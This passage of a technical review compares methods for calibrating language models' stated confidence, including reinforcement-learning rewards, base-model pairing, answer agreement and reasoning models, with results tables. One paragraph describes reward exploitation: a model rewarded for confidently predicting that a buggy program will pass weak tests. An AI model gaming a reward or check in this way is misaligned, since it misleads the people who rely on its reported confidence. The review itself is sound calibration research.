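where $\bar a$ is the share of the model's eight attempts at the same question that were right. Using $\bar a$ makes the target less noisy than a single right-or-wrong result. When the researchers removed the split, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258.

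The absolute value is a weak point because it can favor overconfidence. Suppose the model gets a question right in 70% of attempts but can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. A stated confidence of 0.85 minimizes the average absolute error, but it is 15 points too high. Squared error would be lowest at 0.70. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to calibrated confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but absolute error is not strictly proper.

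Two papers from September 2026 repeated the comparison between plain RLVR, RLCR and DCPO. Wang and colleagues propose a preparatory stage called CalibSFT, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CREDO. All three groups trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems, but their test sets differ, so only numbers within a row are comparable. Each cell gives accuracy and then the ECE of stated confidence.

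| Study | Plain RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO paper | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| CalibSFT paper | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| CREDO paper | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

DCPO didn't reduce accuracy in any of them. RLCR lowered it by one or two points in two studies and raised it by a point in the third. RLCR's worst result was on AIME 2024 in the DCPO paper, where it solved 32.8% of the problems and plain RLVR solved 40.0%, but that gap is about two problems out of thirty. In the same paper, plain RLVR reached 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence, so asking for one can lower a model's accuracy if it hasn't been trained to give it.

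The calibration results are less settled. DCPO had the lowest ECE in two studies and the highest in the third, where it did slightly worse than a model with no calibration training. On code, the CREDO paper reports an ECE of 0.075 and an accuracy of 55.3% for RLCR, and an ECE of 0.153 and an accuracy of 57.6% for DCPO.

### Why stated confidence stays bunched

Even before reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning almost always give high confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5. This makes the rewards above less effective, because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces.

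They show that the push towards a given number is proportional to the probability $\pi_i$ of stating it:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the model's score for that number, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward overall. For example, suppose a question has $p = 0.3$ and the model chooses between stating 0.95 and 0.30. If it states 0.30 half the time, the push towards 0.30 is about 0.106. If it states 0.30 only 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, even though 0.30 is the right number in both cases.

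After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question with a 70% success rate, right responses get 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. They then pick equal numbers of responses for every target, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

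Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its ECE on mathematics from 14.5% to 8.6% and raised its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. Accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. ECE and AUROC improved for all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

Fan and colleagues would rather not have the model write a number at all. CREDO reserves two tokens, H and L, and takes the relative probability of H at a fixed place after the answer:

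$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}$$

This resembles P(True), except that training gives the tokens their meaning. Since $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can adjust them directly to reduce the squared error between $c$ and the target, without sampling numbers and rewarding the good ones. The target mixes the result of one attempt with the average over attempts, as in DCPO, but using squared error removes the bias towards 0.85 in the earlier example. Some bias remains when the model can recognise its better attempts. For example, if this attempt is 90% likely to be right and the question's average is 70%, then with eight attempts and a target that weights the two parts equally, the best report is about 81% instead of 90%.

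CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers, by giving more weight in training to attempts whose results differ most from that confidence. In one training run it reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. When Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR.

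One of their side experiments bears on whether the uncertainty information survives tuning. They took the models trained with the other methods and replaced the number each one wrote with the average over all the numbers it might have written. For plain RLVR on mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 with no retraining, but ECE hardly changed (0.199 to 0.192). The averages ranked the model's answers better than its written numbers did, but they were still too high.

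### Training compared with pairing

None of these studies uses BaseCal or DACA as a baseline, so the comparison has to be indirect. The closest match is between results for Tülu 3 8B after DPO. DACA reduced the model's ECE on MedMCQA from 25.1% to 5.4% without known answers. Fine-tuning on 3,000 marked questions reduced it from 19.5% to 2.4% on a mixture that included MedMCQA. Fine-tuning did somewhat better, but it required labels, and a developer with that many labels has other options too.

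RLVR needs no extra labels, because the training already checks every answer. The methods of Leng and colleagues need only preference pairs. EUA-Cal needs answers for training and some more for choosing the checkpoint. Anyone fine-tuning on a question set will have these. Pairing has its clearest advantage when nobody has marked any answers, or when someone wants to correct a model without retraining it.

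After training, a single model needs fewer computing resources than a pair. Stating a confidence takes a few extra tokens and CREDO's reading adds almost no compute, while BaseCal-ReEval keeps a second model in memory. The extra computation for a single model comes earlier. CalibSFT, for example, needs 50 responses per question, though DACA needs little compute both during and after training.

Both approaches have trouble with new subjects. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of general questions, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. RLCR's ECE was 31.2%, twice its ECE on mathematics but well below the 51.5% for plain RLVR. With CalibSFT it was 18.2%. BaseCal-ReEval, which needs no fitting, averaged 16.4% on five sets, but it was tested with different models and only three of the sets were among Wang's eight. CREDO seems to carry over better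 between related skills. After training on code, its ECE on mathematics was 11.7%, compared with 17.0% for RLCR and 20.5% for DCPO.

Training a model on its stated confidence also gives it a reward to exploit. RLCR's formula rewards the model for accurately predicting whether its answer will pass the automatic check, even when the check is wrong. If a buggy program passes weak tests, for example, the model gets a higher reward for stating high confidence in it. Learned reward models are even easier to exploit, as their bias toward high stated confidence shows. Using a base model only to score finished answers avoids this risk, because the tuned model isn't trained to raise that score. The risk would return if a developer added the base model's score to the reward.

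## Does pairing work for reasoning models, long answers and closed systems?

Researchers have tested pairing mostly on multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer or carry out a long series of actions, and many users can reach them only through a company's interface. Pairing needs a base model that is calibrated and can judge the tuned model's answer, and written reasoning makes both conditions harder to meet.

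### When the base model reasons first

The theory of base calibration requires the model to predict, before its first token, which answers it will give and how often. Suppose a word problem takes six steps of arithmetic. Nearly every solution starts with the same step, whatever total it reaches, so the model can't make a wrong total less likely by changing its opening words. It also can't yet predict how often it would reach each total, so it can't detect that a correction is needed. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that written reasoning helps because the model can't produce the answer straight away, and that this same inability removes the reason to expect calibration.

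They tested written reasoning only on their two sets of maths problems. Base models were well calibrated when they answered these problems directly, but underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose a base model writes 50 solutions to a problem. Twenty-two reach the right answer, and the other 28 are spread over a dozen mistakes, so the right answer is the most common one with only 44% of the solutions. If this happens on nearly every problem, the most common answer is almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is 44%. That figure is a good estimate of the chance that any single solution is right, but it is far too low for the most common answer.

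Tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

A base model's reasoned answers are therefore a poor reference for a tuned model. Fitting the tuned model's confidence to figures like 44% would make it badly underconfident, and fitting a curve that maps 44% to nearly 100% requires known answers. The base model's direct answers are better calibrated, but it solves far fewer problems this way than the tuned model does with reasoning. If the base model solves 15% and the tuned model 90%, a well-calibrated confidence of 15% from the base model is little help in judging the tuned model's answers.

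### Scoring a finished chain of reasoning

The base model could instead read the tuned model's reasoning and score the answer at the end, but the reasoning usually reveals that answer. After "12 boxes of 7 make 74, so the total is", almost any language model will predict 74, even though 12 × 7 is 84. The base model's probability may even be calibrated as a prediction of the next words, because 74 nearly always comes next in such a text, but it doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be correct.

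Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this "implicit answer conditioning". They tested it on models that answer questions about images, using the prediction rejection ratio. The ratio is 0 if confidence ranks answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Questions | Answer probability, no reasoning | Answer probability, with reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, with reasoning |
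|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert subjects) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

Reasoning made answer probability a worse guide to correctness on all four sets, even though it raised accuracy on the last two. Agreement among ten sampled answers became a better guide on every set except the pet photos, where reasoning doesn't help much with the task.

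The model was less confident when its reasoning was longer, so length can't explain the inflated probabilities. To test their own explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 cases from OK-VQA in which the reasoning mentioned the model's answer. They masked every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The result was less clear on MathVista, where random masking made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation.

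*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning also makes text-only models more confident, especially when they are wrong. In the image experiments, each model scored its own answers. In the closest test with a base model, by Zollo and colleagues, Qwen3 base models ranked finished GSM8K solutions worse than chance. A simple next experiment would be to mask the answer before the base model scores it.

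Implicit answer conditioning may also explain the split that Müller and colleagues found among reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose probabilities stayed spread out, kept comparing several options, so their reasoning revealed less about the final answer letter than the reasoning of gpt-oss and Magistral did. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also wrote more. In a separate experiment with long answers, Qwen3's reasoning model averaged 6,827 tokens on GPQA and the two DeepSeek models averaged 4,300 and 5,251, compared with 2,838 and 1,754 for the two gpt-oss models.

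The split is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems. The DeepSeek models tested were distilled versions, Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's responses, so they didn't go through R1's reinforcement learning. Magistral often failed to stop reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to give the letter it considered most correct. The model doesn't normally reach an answer this way. Not all Qwen3 reasoning models do well, either. When Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MathVista, its answer probability had a rejection ratio of 0.011, which is practically chance.

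### Four confidence methods on long answers

In the long-answer experiment, Müller and colleagues gave twelve tuned and reasoning models 250 questions from each of eight sets. The sets ranged from simple arithmetic to GPQA and SciBench, a set of university science problems with numerical answers. On multiple-choice questions, the model judged separately whether each option was correct. The researchers sampled ten responses to nearly every prompt, about 685,000 in total, and applied all four confidence methods to the same responses.

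Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and showed no relation to accuracy in the tuned models. It was somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench, although gpt-oss had done badly on option letters. P(True) did not help either, because its values were close to 0 or 1 in many models.

The third method, claim-conditioned probability, looks at the likely alternatives to each token, estimates how much of the probability is on tokens that keep the same meaning, and multiplies these estimates across the answer. If each of 1,000 tokens gets 99%, the product is about 0.00004, while BaseCal's average for the same answer would be 0.99. Neither number depends much on whether the conclusion is right.

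Only answer agreement tracked accuracy well, and it did so across model families and on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions.

The multiple-choice part of this result is weaker evidence than the arithmetic part, because half of its calibration chart mirrors the other half. If nine of ten responses mark an option correct and one marks it incorrect, the nine get a confidence of 0.9 and the one gets 0.1. Either the nine are right or the one is, so accuracy at 0.1 is always 100% minus accuracy at 0.9. An even split gives a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of exactly 50%, however poor the model is, so the chart's midpoint always lies on the diagonal. The arithmetic questions don't have this symmetry.

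One of the paper's summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups, can also be high when confidence is miscalibrated. If answers with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the correlation is perfect but the confidence is 10 to 30 points too high. The paper also reports ECE, which would detect this.

Müller and colleagues say their result extends the earlier work on base models. But Nakkiran and colleagues had found that tuned models with written reasoning were poorly calibrated on maths, even when confidence was measured by agreement between responses. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the most common answer's share of responses with how often that answer was right, while Müller and colleagues scored every response, including those that gave less common answers. Agreement seems the most useful of the four methods for long answers,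 but it can't guarantee calibration.

### Does agreement make the base model unnecessary?

Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require a base model, but it takes a lot of computation. The reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA, so ten responses take about 42,000 tokens. Generating them in parallel saves time but not computation. A system can also stop sampling once the answers so far agree, a method that *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work.

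Zollo and colleagues' method, BASC, does most of the sampling in advance. It samples two responses to each of a few hundred questions without known answers and records whether they agree. Each comparison gives only a yes or a no, so BASC averages over many questions. If 50 responses have a token probability of about 0.9 and the second response agrees with the first in 30 cases, BASC lowers the confidence of such responses to about 60%. To cover every level of token probability, it fits a curve that never falls as token probability rises. A second version first trains a small predictor of agreement on the model's hidden states. With either version, each new question then needs only one response.

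These are averages over 36 combinations of reasoning models and question sets:

| Confidence measure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC using token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC using a trained predictor | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
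| Same two-stage fit with known answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Fitting either version of BASC took 800 responses. Sampling ten responses instead of one adds nine per question, so BASC needs fewer responses overall after about 90 questions. BASC is as well calibrated as full agreement but much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

BASC is also less dependable on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers fitted it on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, the version based on token probability had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the uncorrected probabilities, which had 0.101. The trained predictor had an ECE of 0.095.

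For reasoning models, BASC does a similar job to DACA without a second model, so a base model is worth adding only if it provides something that agreement among samples doesn't. It is most likely to do so on factual questions. Agreement among 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037 on maths but 0.144 on factual and science questions. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and if the model repeats the same wrong answer, agreement gives that answer high confidence.

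Base models are well calibrated on factual questions when they answer directly, so counting how many of their short answers match the reasoning model's answer could help catch repeated mistakes. Fifty ten-token answers would take only 500 tokens, far fewer than one long chain of reasoning. Examples where the two models disagree would still be a problem.

Agreement is harder to use with a model that acts. Two runs may fix the same bug with different edits, and a system can't send a real email ten times to compare the results. Early mistakes also affect later steps. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines the confidence of each reasoning step with that of earlier steps, because a later step can look certain even when it builds on a doubtful one. A base model has the same problem if it scores the twelfth action while taking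 the first eleven as given. The pairing studies didn't test agents, so we can learn little from them about long series of actions.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts and, once it has finished, the chance that its answer is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train one model to give both estimates, without using a base model.

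The two numbers have different training targets. Suppose the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The target for the first number is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward adds a point for a right answer to two squared-error terms:

$$R = c + \left[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\bar c)^2\right] + \left[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\right]$$

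Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar c$ is the share of right answers among the attempts. Following the output format also earns a point.

Training on everything at once failed because the first number soon collapsed to a few values. All attempts at a problem share the same $\bar c$, so this part of the reward varies little between them and gives a weak training signal. The researchers therefore began by training only the first number and the format, for 400 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

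They compared CALIBER with RLCR and a simplified DCPO, which state confidence only after the answer. All the models trained on maths problems, and the first row shows results on new problems of the same kind. These are the ECEs of the confidence stated after reasoning:

| Questions | RLCR, 7B | DCPO, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLCR, 30B | DCPO, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
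| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.141 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.540 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

CALIBER's accuracy on maths was one or two percentage points below that of plain RLVR. The results in the first row may be slightly too good for every method, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which checkpoint to report. On SimpleQA, the models were right only 5% of the time and remained badly overconfident under every method.

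Finlay and colleagues also tried swapping the two targets, which raised ECE on all three unfamiliar sets for both models, although the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on maths was slightly lower with the swap (0.024 against 0.028). Most of the harm probably comes from the second number. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a first number trained on single results of 1 and 0 should still settle at 0.75 in the example. But if the target for the second number is always 0.75, training does little to make that number reflect information the model gained while solving the problem.

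On the unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points after a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 after a wrong one. These changes are in the right direction but small, so the model's final confidence depends heavily on its initial estimate from the question.

A base model can't easily supply either number. Its direct answers reflect how likely it is to succeed without reasoning, and its score for a finished solution is distorted by implicit answer conditioning.

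### Who can use which method

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* sorts confidence methods by whether they need a model's hidden states, its token probabilities or only its output. The methods discussed so far have these requirements:

| Method | From the base model | From the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BaseCal-ReEval | Token probabilities | Text of the answer |
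| BaseCal-Proj | Hidden states for fitting, then the output layer | Hidden states |
| DACA and SupportCal | Option probabilities for fitting | Option probabilities |
| Dual-Align | Hidden states for fitting | Hidden states for fitting, then option scores |
| Averaging weights | All weights | All weights |
| Averaging scores | Scores at every token | Scores at every token |
| Answer agreement | Nothing | Several responses |
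| BASC with an outside text encoder | Nothing | Two responses per question for fitting, then one |

A company with a closed model can use any of these methods internally, but its customers can use fewer. If they can see the probabilities of the answer options, they can fit a temperature using another developer's base model, as in the DACA experiments on GPT-4o. If they see only text, they can still run BaseCal-ReEval with an outside base model, though its knowledge will differ from the closed model's. If the company also hides the reasoning, the base model has to evaluate the final answer without it.

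The version of BASC for closed models uses Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to convert each question and response into numbers, then learns to predict agreement from them. Its average ECE was 0.083, the same as for the version that uses the reasoning model's own hidden states with two responses per question. Customers who can pay for some sampling may therefore not need probabilities or a base model.

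Even for open models, a matching base version isn't always available, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Even a matching base model may have trained on more than ordinary text, because developers can add instructions, answers from chat assistants and worked solutions to the pretraining data. Müller and colleagues note that the training data for the models they tested is unavailable, so outsiders can't check how much of this material the base models were trained on.

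Such data doesn't necessarily harm calibration, because pretraining still uses a proper loss, but it can if a tuned model wrote the answers. Suppose A is the correct answer to 70% of questions of some kind, but all the training examples were written by a tuned model that always says A. The new base model then minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 100%. It is calibrated to the tuned model's answers but overconfident about the truth, so pairing it with a tuned model would pass on the overconfidence that pairing is meant to correct.

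Worked solutions could also make it harder to get the direct answers on which a base model's calibration depends, if the model has learned to reason by default. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. On maths questions, the researchers had to exclude direct answers that ran to more than 15 characters before the first line break.

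The available measurements don't show that this has damaged base models' calibration yet. The Qwen3 base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated on competition maths when they did answer directly. But a developer can't assume the same of the next release. Checking it properly takes questions with known answers, and the main reason to use a base model is to avoid needing them. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapter test needs no known answers, but it shows only whether a model can predict its own answers, so a model that has copied an assistant's overconfidence could easily pass it.
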